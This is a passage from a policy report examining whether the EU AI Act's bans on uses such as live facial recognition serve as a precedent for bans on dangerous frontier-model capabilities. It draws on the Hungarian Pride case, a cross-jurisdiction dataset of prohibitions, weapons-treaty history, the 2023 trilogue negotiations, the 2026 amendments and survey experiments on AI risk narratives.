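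The most serious known challenge to Article 5 came from Hungary's government. In March 2025, about six weeks after the ban on live facial recognition took effect, Hungary's parliament passed laws against Pride marches that also let police use facial recognition to identify participants. EDRi's *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary* reports that participants risked large fines and that police could use the same power to identify jaywalkers. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, Liberties and the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union asked the Commission to start infringement proceedings, the EU's procedure against a member state that breaks EU law (Biometric Update's *Hungary law permitting live facial recognition at outlawed Pride event challenged*). Nearly 50 groups appealed to the Commission before the Budapest march in June.

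A Commission spokesperson told Euronews that the legality of the practice would depend on whether the police identified people live or afterwards. Article 5 prohibits only live identification, with exceptions such as an imminent terrorist threat or the search for a missing person, neither of which covers attending a parade. The Act's definition of "real-time" includes short delays, so that the police cannot evade the ban by waiting a few minutes, but it does not specify how long a short delay can be. EDRi's *Legal analysis* concludes that the Hungarian laws violate the ban. The US digital-rights group EFF complained that the Commission had yet to respond to the groups' appeal.

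If the rights groups are right, Hungary passed a law that breached Article 5 only weeks after the ban took effect, and it faced no quick consequence. The ban gave Hungarian campaigners a specific legal claim, which has some value even before a court rules on it. But Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, thought the same practice would clearly breach EU data protection law too, so in his view campaigners would have had a legal argument without Article 5.

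A ban can also change what companies do without any cases, because they may quietly drop a product or never launch it, but nobody has counted those decisions. In 2026, legislators postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports, but they also added "nudifier" apps to the list of prohibitions. Governments were evidently willing to keep banning things while loosening other parts of the Act, which is some evidence that they accept this form of law.

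### What twenty jurisdictions have banned

If use bans lead to capability bans in other countries too, governments with many use bans should tend to adopt more capability bans. Schwab and colleagues provide the best data for checking this. They collected 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills on general-purpose AI from their twenty jurisdictions and coded the relevant clauses one by one.

Of the 127 prohibitions identified, 90 address a use, 24 a capability, and 13 an outcome, meaning a specified harmful result regardless of the system's design or anyone's intent. Authorities enforcing an outcome ban would depend on incident reports and liability claims.

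The use bans are also more often legally binding. About half of them (roughly 45) are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the capability bans (roughly five). About half of the use bans name some way of detecting a breach, compared with two-fifths of the capability bans. None of the 127 prohibitions sets a capability threshold at which it takes effect. The EU and South Korea have thresholds based on computing power, at 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> operations respectively, but these only help decide which models carry extra duties.

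Use bans and capability bans are concentrated in different places. The EU, Brazil and Taiwan have more than half of the use bans, while the United Arab Emirates has ten of the 24 capability bans, Australia has six and India has three. If use bans set a precedent for capability bans, the same places should have many of both. This pattern is only weak evidence against the precedent argument, because most of the Emirati rules are advice. A government can easily write in an ethics charter that AI must never autonomously hurt or deceive people. Schwab and colleagues recorded only two binding provisions in the Emirates, both conditional bans on commercial deployment that apply in a Dubai financial free zone, so at least eight of the country's ten capability bans are not binding.

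South Korea is a more useful comparison because it has binding duties for developers of very large models, but mostly restricts AI uses and seldom bans them. The EU has both strict use bans and strict duties for models. These two cases suggest that a government can regulate frontier models without first banning many uses. The EU might have both sets of rules because it is generally willing to regulate technology, rather than because one led to the other.

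### Why use bans came more easily

Schwab and colleagues explain the imbalance by noting that prohibitions are most concentrated on manipulation, children's safety and human rights, where older law already forbade the conduct and had someone to enforce it. A legislature only has to amend a statute to cover the AI version of an existing offence. Capability bans have no such predecessor in domestic AI law.

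On this account, precedent does seem to matter, but within a single subject. A law against child abuse images made it easier to ban AI-generated ones. By the same reasoning, the natural precedent for a red line on AI help with biological weapons is existing law on those weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already obliges its members to prohibit the development of such weapons on their territory, so a legislator could present an AI rule as an extension of that duty. A ban on face-scanning cameras would add little to the case for such a rule.

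The most dangerous capabilities have hardly any rules to build on. Schwab and colleagues found one prohibition on help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and none on offensive cyber capability. They did find several on loss of control, in four incompatible forms:

- Emirati ethics documents forbid AI to hurt or deceive humans autonomously.
- The Australian state of New South Wales limits self-replication and asks for a real-time off-switch.
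- Indian guidelines require human approval for critical autonomous actions.
- The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models has developers commit not to proceed in certain circumstances.

A drafter looking for a model clause would have to choose among a moral principle, an engineering requirement, an approval procedure and a company's own promise. The four have no threshold or trigger in common.

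Campaigners most want to copy the wording of absolute bans, which allow no exceptions or conditions, but these bans are also the least monitored. Of the 39 absolute bans, 27 name no way to detect a breach. Schwab and colleagues say this is because absolute bans usually appear in criminal statutes and ethics charters, which rely on complaints, ordinary policing or damage to reputation and give nobody a continuing duty to look for breaches. Conditional bans tend to sit in regulatory systems that already have inspectors. In the EU, 90 percent of the prohibitions are conditional.

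Advance testing matters less for a use ban, because someone usually notices the harm. An employee can see the camera that reads her face and complain. But nobody knows that a model can guide a novice towards a pathogen until someone tests the model or uses it that way. A capability ban copied from criminal law would therefore lack the testing it needs most. Product-safety law, which requires inspections and paperwork, would be a better template, although it sounds less like a red line.

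Eleven jurisdictions have set up a body to evaluate AI models, but these bodies' findings have few consequences. None of the bodies has a stated duty to monitor for breaches of a prohibition. The EU's AI Office gained the power to punish some breaches three days after Schwab and colleagues closed their dataset.

### What a snapshot can't show

Schwab and colleagues describe the rules in place on 30 July 2026. The precedent argument is about what happens next, and a count from one day can't show whether a government adopted one kind of ban because another had worked. Article 5 was then less than eighteen months old. If legislators need five or ten years to learn from a ban and extend it, the data would look the same.

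The sample also biases the result towards use bans. These governments have no frontier developers of their own, so they cannot easily regulate the laboratories that might train a dangerous model, but they can and do regulate the employers, platforms and police forces that use AI. The study excludes the United States and China, which could regulate laboratories directly. It also excludes defence and national security, where governments may have unpublished rules on weapons-related AI.

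The counts also depend on a document's length, because Schwab and colleagues made one record for each section. A long statute therefore counts for more than a short one that does the same thing. The study did not observe whether anyone obeys the rules. Its informants in Japan and Chile described official advice that companies treat as an order or that has changed what companies do, so the label "non-binding" sometimes understates a rule's force.

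A fairer test would repeat the count. Schwab and colleagues suggest doing so after twelve months, mainly to see whether the patterns last. After several rounds, researchers could check whether governments that had binding use bans at the start added more capability bans than governments that did not. They would still have to account for a general appetite for regulation, which may lead governments to adopt both kinds of ban.

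Several countries have borrowed the EU's category of high-risk systems, which depends on what people use an AI system for, but no jurisdiction outside the EU in the sample has adopted by name its category of general-purpose models. Chile's government drafted a bill closely modelled on the AI Act, according to an expert whom Schwab and colleagues consulted, and academics, companies and civil-society groups all opposed it at public hearings. The administration that took office in March 2026 has not pushed it forward. The bill dates from 2024, before Article 5 applied, so its drafters could not yet know the results of the text they were copying.

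Companies may also find it easy to obey the EU's rules in Europe alone. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument that AI rules spread less readily than data protection rules did. Firms rebuilt their data systems to satisfy the EU's data protection law and had no reason to keep a weaker version elsewhere. An AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and change only the documentation. Frontier models may be an exception if safety rules require changes to the model itself, because training a separate version for each market would be expensive. If so, a capability rule might spread further than a use ban once a large market had adopted it.

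### What frontier AI proposals cite

A law or draft on frontier AI that cited use bans as its authority would be direct evidence that they had served as a precedent. The closest evidence so far comes from campaigners. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* lists Article 5 among signs that red lines are taking shape, alongside state laws in Texas, New York and California, a Brazilian bill that would ban social scoring and autonomous weapons, and UNESCO's Recommendation. It argues that governments can build an international agreement on these foundations.

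The essay cites use bans mainly to show that governments are willing to forbid things. For rules on what a model must never do, it draws on nuclear and aviation safety instead. It also acknowledges that few existing efforts fully anticipate the risks of the most advanced systems.

Other writers on catastrophic risk draw on other sources. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* draws on weapons law and the life sciences, where the US framework for "dual-use research of concern" governs experiments that could help someone cause mass harm. It describes this framework as the most technically mature attempt to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Scher and colleagues cite the protocol on blinding lasers. California's SB 53 applies its duties to "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", and Schwab and colleagues cite research that found no direct counterpart to either term in the EU's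 rules.

One existing rule resembles a capability ban. According to the OECD-site essay, providers of generative AI in China must demonstrate that their models will not produce prohibited content on sensitive topics. Red-line campaigners want developers to demonstrate in the same way that their models will not help build bioweapons. The Chinese rule is an awkward precedent because it restricts political speech, so rights advocates have reason to oppose it even if they support a similar duty for weapons. The rule does show that a state can impose this kind of duty on developers, though usually avoiding a sensitive subject is a far lower standard than never helping a determined terrorist.

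### Weapons treaties as a comparison

Disarmament offers longer histories in which to look for a move from banning use to banning development.

| Weapon | Earlier rule | Later ban on development | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 1925 ban on use in war | 1972 | 47 |
| Chemical weapons | 1925 ban on use in war | 1993 | 68 |
| Anti-personnel mines | 1980 limits on use | 1997 | 17 |
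| Cluster munitions | General rules against indiscriminate attacks | 2008 | No specific earlier treaty |
| Blinding lasers | 1995 ban on use and transfer | None | 31 so far |

Chemical and biological weapons best support the argument that use bans set a precedent for capability bans. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited their use in war but left states free to develop and stockpile them. Two later conventions banned development and stockpiling, and both acknowledge the protocol in their preambles. The main article of the 1972 convention does not separately prohibit use because its drafters relied on the protocol for that. No agreement on frontier AI yet relies explicitly on an earlier use ban in this way.

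The two cases are weaker evidence than the dates suggest. The biological ban took nearly half a century and the chemical one two-thirds of a century, which would be far too slow for anyone who expects superintelligence within a decade. Other events also helped bring about the chemical ban. Iraq's gas attacks in the 1980s made the talks more urgent, and the end of the Cold War made agreement easier.

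The ban on using blinding lasers, by contrast, never led to a ban on developing them. Governments adopted it in 1995, before any army had fielded the lasers widely. States may have seen no need to ban development, since nobody went on to use the lasers in large numbers. That reasoning does not apply to superintelligence, because Scher and colleagues fear an accident during development.

The bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions developed differently. A 1980 protocol limited how armies could use landmines, and governments tightened it in 1996 without banning the weapon. Campaigners who considered this inadequate backed a separate treaty, which in 1997 prohibited using, developing, producing, stockpiling and transferring anti-personnel mines all at once. The earlier limits helped bring about this ban mainly because campaigners were dissatisfied with them. Campaigners also won a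 2008 convention that banned the use and development of cluster munitions together.

Limits on development can come before a ban on use, as they did with nuclear weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to make or acquire them, at a time when no global treaty banned their use.

Governments banned the use of chemical and biological weapons before they banned their manufacture. With mines, they went from limiting use to banning use and manufacture together. The equivalent step for AI would be to go from banning live facial recognition by police to banning the making or selling of such systems, which rights groups asked the EU to do in 2021. A capability ban on help with bioweapons concerns a different technology, different companies and a different danger. The history of disarmament supports the idea that bans expand within a subject,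 but gives little reason to expect them to lead to bans on other subjects.

The mine and cluster munition treaties also show a limit on coalitions of willing states. The United States, Russia and China joined neither. A mine treaty without them can still prevent injuries in the countries that joined, but a treaty on frontier AI without the United States and China would leave out most of the laboratories it was meant to restrain. Coalitions can also lose members, as when Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice in 2025 that they would leave the mine treaty because of the threat from Russia.

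### When a ban goes unenforced

A ban that governments ignore can also set a discouraging precedent, because opponents of the next ban can cite it. Rights groups' complaints about Hungary lend some weight to this worry. Before enforcement of the AI Act began, researchers and civil-society organisations wrote to the Commission's leaders that the credibility of the whole system depended on using penalties where appropriate. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, expected the first three to six months to "set the tone for years" (Joana Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). That period ends between November 2026 and February 2027.

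The writer Anton Leicht, discussed by Schwab and colleagues, thinks the AI Act has faltered because the EU keeps delaying it and because enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. He advises governments without a frontier developer to concentrate on how people deploy AI. He is criticizing the Act as a whole more than Article 5. Still, a legislator who followed his advice would respond to the EU's difficulties with more rules on use and none on frontier development, which would undercut the argument that use bans set a precedent for capability bans.

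Defenders of the bans argue that it is too early to call Article 5 a failure, because many of the authorities responsible for it were not yet in place in the spring of 2026. Fines may also be a poor measure of enforcement. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, as he said they had under EU data protection and cybersecurity law. An order to stop using a system can cost a company more than a single fine.

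Use bans may also be easier to enforce politically than rules for frontier models. Joana Soares reports that Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law. Cases against the largest model providers would provoke the same reaction, while Washington would probably not notice a case against a European employer that scans its workers' faces. National authorities could easily build a record of successful cases if they had the staff.

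The 1925 Geneva Protocol is evidence that a badly enforced ban can still be useful. Italy broke it in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Iraq broke it in the war with Iran. Governments eventually responded by strengthening the rule, and the violations became an argument for banning chemical weapons themselves, not just their use. Landmine campaigners likewise treated a weak protocol as a reason to demand a strong treaty. A failed ban seems to lead to a stronger one when people can see the victims and still think the conduct was wrong.

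That reply is less reassuring for catastrophic risk. The Biological Weapons Convention banned development without providing for inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining. The world survived that breach, and governments had the chance to learn from it and repair the ban. Advocates of red lines against catastrophic AI risk fear a first breach that leaves nobody able to correct the mistake, so a capability ban would need working detection from the start.

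Regulators can add a way to detect violations to an existing ban. In 2023 the Dubai International Financial Centre, the free zone that issued the only binding Emirati provisions in the Schwab dataset, prohibited certain commercial uses of AI unless they met conditions. In 2026 it created a scheme for independent bodies to certify that companies meet those conditions. Governments could do the same for older use bans, and the officials who set up such a scheme would learn things that apply to any AI rule, such as how to accredit testers and what evidence to demand.

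Enforcing a use ban could offer the most direct lessons for frontier AI in a case about manipulation. If users complained that a chatbot exploited lonely people in ways Article 5 forbids, and the company behind the chatbot had also trained the underlying model, the AI Office would handle the case itself. The office also supervises the duties of advanced-model providers on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and require corrective measures. Its officials would have to show what the model does to people and whether the company's safeguards work, which is much closer to enforcing a capability ban than checking whether a shopping mall has banned cameras.

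## Biometric bans and foundation-model rules in the EU AI Act

The AI Office handles both manipulative chatbots and models with dangerous capabilities because EU negotiators put the two subjects into one law. In 2023 they bargained over police facial recognition and duties for foundation models (the term then used for general-purpose models) in the same meetings and under the same deadline. If progress on one agenda hinders the other, there should be evidence of it in these talks.

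But nobody in the talks proposed banning a dangerous capability. The model rules are the closest the Act comes to a red line against catastrophic risk, but they only require documentation, testing and reporting.

### What each side wanted

The Commission drafts EU laws, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must then agree on the text. The three institutions do the hardest bargaining in closed meetings called trilogues.

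The Commission's 2021 draft prohibited police from using live biometric identification at a distance in public places, except to look for victims of any crime, avert an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or find suspects in 32 categories of crime. The Council widened the exceptions in December 2022, for instance to cover threats to critical infrastructure. Parliament voted in June 2023 to remove them all and to apply the ban to everyone, not just the police. These positions appear in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a 17 October note from Spain, which then chaired the Council.

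Parliament also wanted to ban biometric identification from recorded footage. The only exception was for police prosecuting serious crimes with a judge's authorisation (Pingen 2023, *EP's Amendments to the AI Act*).

The Commission's draft had no rules for foundation models. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Parliament added an article with duties on fundamental rights, energy efficiency and the disclosure of AI-generated content, as Liboreiro reports in *Marathon talks in Brussels fail to reach deal on EU AI Act*. The Council had instead chosen to regulate general-purpose *systems* that might end up inside a high-risk product, and left the Commission to adjust the requirements later.

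France, Germany and Italy, the EU's three largest economies, then objected to legal duties for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead. They also wanted no sanctions at first, according to Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions, Europe's co-legislators are pulling out*. France and Germany argued that the planned rules would hurt European companies such as the French start-up Mistral.

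Parliament put the biometric bans and the duties on foundation models into a single negotiating mandate, which two of its committees approved in May 2023 by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions (European Parliament's *AI Act*). Governments were resisting both, so a trade between the two agendas would have meant Parliament giving up part of one of its own demands to save the other.

### The walk-out and the "interlinked" clusters

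In October 2023, Dragoș Tudorache, a liberal who led the talks for Parliament with the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei, named three stumbling blocks: foundation models, the question of who would enforce the law, and the police exceptions (Fleming-Jones (2023), in *EU AI Act trilogue to wrangle foundation models, governance issues*). A trilogue on 24 October settled none of them. The law firm Morgan Lewis reported in *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023) that negotiators were considering a "package deal" for the next trilogue, on 6 December.

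On 10 November, Parliament's representatives walked out of a preparatory meeting after France and Germany asked to withdraw the foundation-model rules. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that he would have given the law a "0% or 10% chance" that day. Five days later he again put its chances at fifty-fifty.

At an IAPP conference that week, Tudorache said, "These three clusters are interlinked," and added that negotiators had to solve them in parallel. This remark best supports the idea of a trade, but it has at least one more ordinary reading, in which enforcement connected the other two clusters without anyone having to swap one for the other. How to enforce the act depended on what negotiators decided about models. National authorities can inspect cameras, but the Spanish presidency thought that rules for models would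 need a central body with scarce expertise, which became the AI Office. The October note also suggested that the Office help the Commission examine complaints about biometrics.

Benifei said in the same week that Parliament "can't concede too much on law enforcement". He was evidently expecting to concede something.

### From the November offers to the December deal

Spain prepared its offers on the two subjects in separate papers. In a note of 24 November with the same title as October's, the Council of the European Union recorded "very limited flexibilities" among governments on the list of prohibitions. The presidency proposed to accept four of Parliament's additions in whole or in part:

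- a ban on scraping faces from the internet or CCTV;
- a ban on emotion recognition, but only in workplaces and schools;
- a "very limited" ban on sorting people by sensitive characteristics;
- a narrow ban on predicting that an individual will commit a crime.

Uses that Parliament wanted banned and governments did not would become "high-risk" instead. Governments would also accept tighter limits on live identification.

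Four days later the Council of the European Union circulated the paper on models. In it, the presidency proposed light but binding duties for all general-purpose models and extra duties for models with "systemic risk". The paper defined this as a risk of serious harm to society, including to national security and public health, from the most capable models. It presumed that a model had such high capabilities if it was trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

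The final trilogue began on the afternoon of Wednesday 6 December and ran for 22 hours. When negotiators suspended it on Thursday, they had agreed in principle on foundation models but not on police use of AI. Eunews reported that Parliament's team was under pressure to accept the Council's position "almost in toto", which included letting police sort people by race, politics or religion where there was a link to a specific threat.

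Parliament's team was divided. In *The Member States' Wish List*, Henning published the text the Council had proposed, headed "Prohibitions – final deal". He cites a report by the news site Euractiv that Tudorache supported the Council's demands, at least temporarily, as did Iratxe García Pérez, who led the social democrats in Parliament and whose party governed Spain. Benifei opposed them. Parliament's negotiators eventually agreed on a list of counter-demands with more prohibitions, and the two sides reached a deal late on Friday 8 December.

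### What survived of Parliament's position

The table compares Parliament's mandate with the Act as it became law in 2024.

| Subject | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Live identification by police in public | Banned without exception | Banned, except to find certain victims, avert grave threats or locate suspects in 16 categories of crime |
| Identification from recorded footage | Banned, except for serious crimes with a judge's authorisation | High-risk; targeted searches for a suspect or convict need authorisation |
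| Emotion recognition | Banned in policing, border control, workplaces and schools | Banned in workplaces and schools |
| Crime prediction | Banned for individuals and groups | Banned for individuals, if it relies solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Scraping of faces | Banned | Banned |
| Documentation of foundation models | Binding duty | Binding duty |
| Reducing the risks of foundation models | Duty for every developer | Duty only for developers of models with systemic risk |

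Parliament did not win the policing demand it had pressed hardest. The digital-rights network EDRi listed the results the next day in *EU AI Act* (2023). Its policy adviser Ella Jakubowska called the biometrics package "at best lukewarm" and complained that the EU had taken steps to legalise live public facial recognition. However, the final list of prohibitions is longer than in the Commission's 2021 draft, and the police exceptions are tighter. EDRi acknowledged that the conditions were narrower than governments had wanted.

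Parliament did better on foundation models. Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach "seems to have prevailed" despite pressure from France, Germany and Italy. Developers can use codes of practice to meet their legal duties, but the codes don't replace those duties. The final Act presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That threshold is a tenth of the one in the November paper, so it covers smaller models and is much closer to what Parliament wanted.

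Even so, Parliament did not get its original article, which would have required every developer to reduce a model's foreseeable risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The deal requires this only of companies that develop a few very large models. A company that trains a smaller model mainly has to document it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The part of the model rules that survived most intact is the part closest to the concerns of catastrophic-risk advocates.

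### Was one traded for the other?

Several facts are consistent with a trade between the two issues. Governments gave way on foundation models first, Parliament then came under pressure over police use of AI, and Tudorache had called the subjects interlinked. A minister who had just accepted rules that his country's start-ups disliked might well have expected something in return the next morning.

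The order of events doesn't prove this. Points agreed in a trilogue normally stay provisional until negotiators agree on the whole text, so on Friday Parliament could still have reopened the model rules and governments could still have withdrawn them. Negotiators may also leave the hardest subject until last for ordinary reasons.

A better test is to compare the policing terms on offer before the model agreement with those in the final Act. If Parliament had conceded police powers in exchange for the model rules, the later terms should be worse for Parliament, but they are roughly the same. The four bans in the presidency's paper of 24 November all appear in the Act, with much the same limits. In the text that Henning published, the Council wanted live identification to be available for suspects in 19 categories of crime. The Act allows 16, dropping computer crime, arson and trafficking in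 cultural goods. The Council wanted to let police start in an emergency and seek approval within 48 hours, which the Act cuts to 24. The Act is looser on who can give approval, since it accepts an independent administrative authority as well as a judge, while the Council's text required a judge.

This comparison shows that the governments' offer did not get worse, but it does not show what Parliament could have won by bargaining only about the police. Benifei's side might have held out into January for a complete ban, but governments might have abandoned the law first.

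The trades recorded at the time were all within policing. The October note proposed what it called a package, in which Parliament would accept fewer bans and the uses it stopped trying to ban would be classed as high-risk, possibly with monitoring at EU level. In November the presidency told governments that they had to accept some form of assessment of a system's effects on fundamental rights, and described this duty as closely linked to the prohibitions and police exceptions. It also suggested that governments keep the option of using systems that had not yet passed their checks in emergencies, without a judge's approval, and that "in exchange" the Commission be able to review such decisions.

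Benifei described the bargain in similar terms minutes before the final trilogue began, telling an event by video that Parliament had to balance "some openings" on the exceptions with independent supervision, "so that the state does not control itself". Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner in charge of the file, afterwards spoke in a statement of balancing AI's usefulness to law enforcement against citizens' rights (European Commission, 2023). Neither man mentioned foundation models as part of the bargain. Politicians don't always disclose their trades publicly, but the papers written privately for governments follow the same pattern.

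One outside account, *Landmark AI Deal* from the Washington think tank CEPA, does report a trade, in which Parliament accepted an exemption for military AI "in return" for bans on some biometric uses. That trade, too, concerned state power and did not involve foundation models.

There is no good evidence that negotiators traded away the biometric ban to get the model rules. There is some evidence that the model rules hurt the ban in a smaller way. Models and enforcement took up the first 22 hours, and negotiators turned to the police exceptions when everyone was tired and the politicians had publicly committed themselves to finishing. Tudorache had called 6 December "the last date", with European elections due the following June. Such a deadline favours the side that minds less if the law fails, and governments that wanted to keep using facial recognition had less to lose. The social democrats'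 interest in a success for the Spanish presidency probably mattered too, and was unrelated to AI models.

Rights advocates also lost ground after the deal, while officials and advisers were writing the exact wording. In January 2024 Svenja Hahn, a German liberal who had followed the legislation for her group, complained that the Spanish presidency had let the text depart from the agreement on crucial points. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2024) reports that she called this "unspeakable" and objected especially to the clauses on biometric recognition. One change fits her complaint. EDRi and Henning had both understood in December that police could search recorded footage only for people linked to a *serious* crime, but the final Act requires only "a criminal offence".

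### What the model rules gained and risked by sharing a law

The biometric bans seem to have helped the model rules in a way that isn't part of the precedent argument. When ChatGPT appeared, the EU already had an AI bill before Parliament, with committees, expert staff and a timetable, so supporters of model duties could add an article to it. A new law in 2023 would have needed a Commission proposal, which takes years, and France, Germany and Italy could have tried to stop it at the outset. Because Parliament attached the duties to a bill that most governments wanted, the three had to choose between accepting some rules and blocking the whole Act.

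The campaign for bans on surveillance and social scoring helped put the AI Act on the agenda, although the Commission wrote most of it as product-safety law. Legislators then added rules for foundation models to a bill designed for other purposes. They could do this without believing that a ban on social scoring was a good precedent for testing frontier models.

The walk-out shows that rules in the same bill can fail together. For several days, a dispute over foundation models endangered every biometric ban, including the ban on face scraping, to which governments had few objections. Rights advocates had started first and carried most of the risk. If Zenner's first estimate had been right, they would have lost years of work over an article that was not in the original bill.

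### The 2026 amendments

The EU reopened the Act less than two years after adopting it. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package meant to simplify the law, was urgent because the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and companies and authorities were not ready.

Negotiators agreed on the amendments on 7 May 2026. Systems for biometrics, education, employment, law enforcement and border management now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and AI inside regulated products has until 2 August 2028 (IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*). Member states' ambassadors confirmed the compromise on 13 May (Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*, 2026), and Parliament adopted it on 16 June.

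The delay affects the rules that rights advocates received in 2023 in exchange for giving up three bans. Governments had refused to ban emotion recognition by police, the sorting of people by biometric data in general, and identification from recorded footage, so the presidency offered to classify these uses as high-risk. The conditions that come with that classification will now start sixteen months late. A border force that buys emotion-recognition software in early 2027 will break neither the prohibition, which covers only workplaces and schools, nor the high-risk duties, which will not yet apply. Data protection law will still bind it.

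The same package added the ban on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material that applies from December 2026, the first addition to the list of prohibitions since the Act became law. In a note to governments before the last round of talks, the Council of the European Union (2026) asked them to accept wording for the ban that the presidency had already negotiated with Parliament, subject only to minor changes. The main dispute was over Parliament's proposal to move some or all product-safety laws onto a list that would largely spare manufacturers the Act's direct requirements. Governments opposed this almost unanimously. On this issue the two institutions had reversed their positions from 2023, when Parliament wanted more regulation and the Council wanted exceptions.

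The timetable for the foundation-model rules did not change, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began in August as planned. But advocates of limits on catastrophic risk did not gain a prohibition. One member state's suggestion to ban AI intended for malware attacks on critical infrastructure did not become law.

Rights advocates therefore both won and lost in 2026, while the people most worried about frontier models kept the rules they had. The model rules did not cause the delay, so this was not another case of crowding out. Companies that make or use hiring software, medical devices and cameras wanted more time, and would have wanted it even if foundation models did not exist.

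The new ban did not need a broad alliance either. Governments that had fought for weeks to preserve police exceptions had no use of their own for fake nude pictures to protect. This suggests that bans on particular uses pass much more easily when the offenders would be private individuals and companies than when the offender would be the state. That is somewhat encouraging for advocates of red lines, since few governments want AI systems to help strangers build weapons. But governments do want offensive cyber capabilities for themselves, so they seem likely to resist limits on those as they resisted limits on police use.

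### Fines

Under the Act, a company that engages in a prohibited practice can be fined up to 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher. A general-purpose model provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to 3 percent or €15 million.

In both cases the percentage exceeds the fixed sum once turnover passes €500 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €700 million for unlawful emotion recognition in its call centres, and up to €300 million for failing to assess whether its most powerful model could cause a catastrophe.

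The EU AI Act's maximum fine is more than twice as high for breaking a ban as for breaching a duty, whether the duty concerns present harms or catastrophic risks. According to IAPP's account of the 2023 deal, breaches of the rules for high-risk systems, which protect people from unfair hiring software and faulty policing tools, carry a maximum of 3 percent or €15 million, as do breaches of the foundation-model rules. If legislators added a red line on weapons help to the list of prohibitions, it would automatically carry the 7 percent fine, as the new ban on intimate images already does. A company that releases an image generator without reasonable safeguards against such images now faces a higher maximum fine than one that neglects the biological risks of a frontier model.

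France, Germany and Italy had at first wanted no sanctions, so the 3 percent fines were a defeat for them, but they got a delay. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could fine providers for breaching them.

The larger fine also deters surveillance less than it appears to. A police force has no turnover, and the Act lets each member state decide to what extent, if at all, its public authorities can be fined. In a case like Hungary's, the government that gave the police the power to scan a crowd would also help decide whether they could be fined for using it.

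## Whether attention, money and access are limited pools

In the EU negotiations, time was scarce, and the police exceptions came up after most of it had gone. Elsewhere, if the two agendas compete at all, they compete for public concern, donors' money and meetings with officials. Any one of these could be scarce while the others were plentiful, so each needs its own evidence.

### What crowding out would look like in data

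Crowding out means that one cause ends up with less than it would have had because another has gained. Faster growth in one cause is not enough to show this. Nobody can observe how much attention or money rights advocates would have had without the warnings of extinction, so a study has to estimate it.

An experiment can test whether warnings of catastrophic AI risk draw public attention away from present harms. Researchers show warnings of extinction to some people and not to others, then ask everyone how worried they are about harms such as bias and job losses. If the warnings distract, the people who read them will be less worried. Outside experiments, a similar sign would be a drop in searches or news stories about present harms whenever catastrophic risk is in the headlines.

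The clearest sign that money is a limited pool would be a foundation that funded both kinds of work and then moved its budget from one to the other. A fall in grants to rights groups during a boom in AI safety funding would be weaker evidence, because foundations cut budgets for many reasons. If access is limited, officials' diaries, guest lists and speaking slots should show rights groups getting fewer meetings and invitations after catastrophic-risk advocates arrived.

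Each test also applies in the other direction. Soares complains that some people who believe AI poses an extinction risk talk to politicians about lesser concerns. His complaint implies that worry about deepfakes or bias can use up a lawmaker's interest before anyone mentions superintelligence.

### Three experiments on distraction

The best evidence on attention comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), by two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, none of whom took part in more than one. The participants were 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

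Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Another read five about present dangers, and a third read five about AI's benefits. The control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the study, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened. The table shows the effect of reading the existential-risk headlines. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested.

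| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harms | 1–5 | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI can cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| Immediate harms are likely | 1–10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harms would have a large impact | 1–10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5 percent threshold, three or four of them would look significant by chance even if every one were false.

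Warnings of extinction made people more worried about extinction but did not reliably reduce their other worries. In the first study, the warnings also increased concern about immediate harms. In every group of the third study, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

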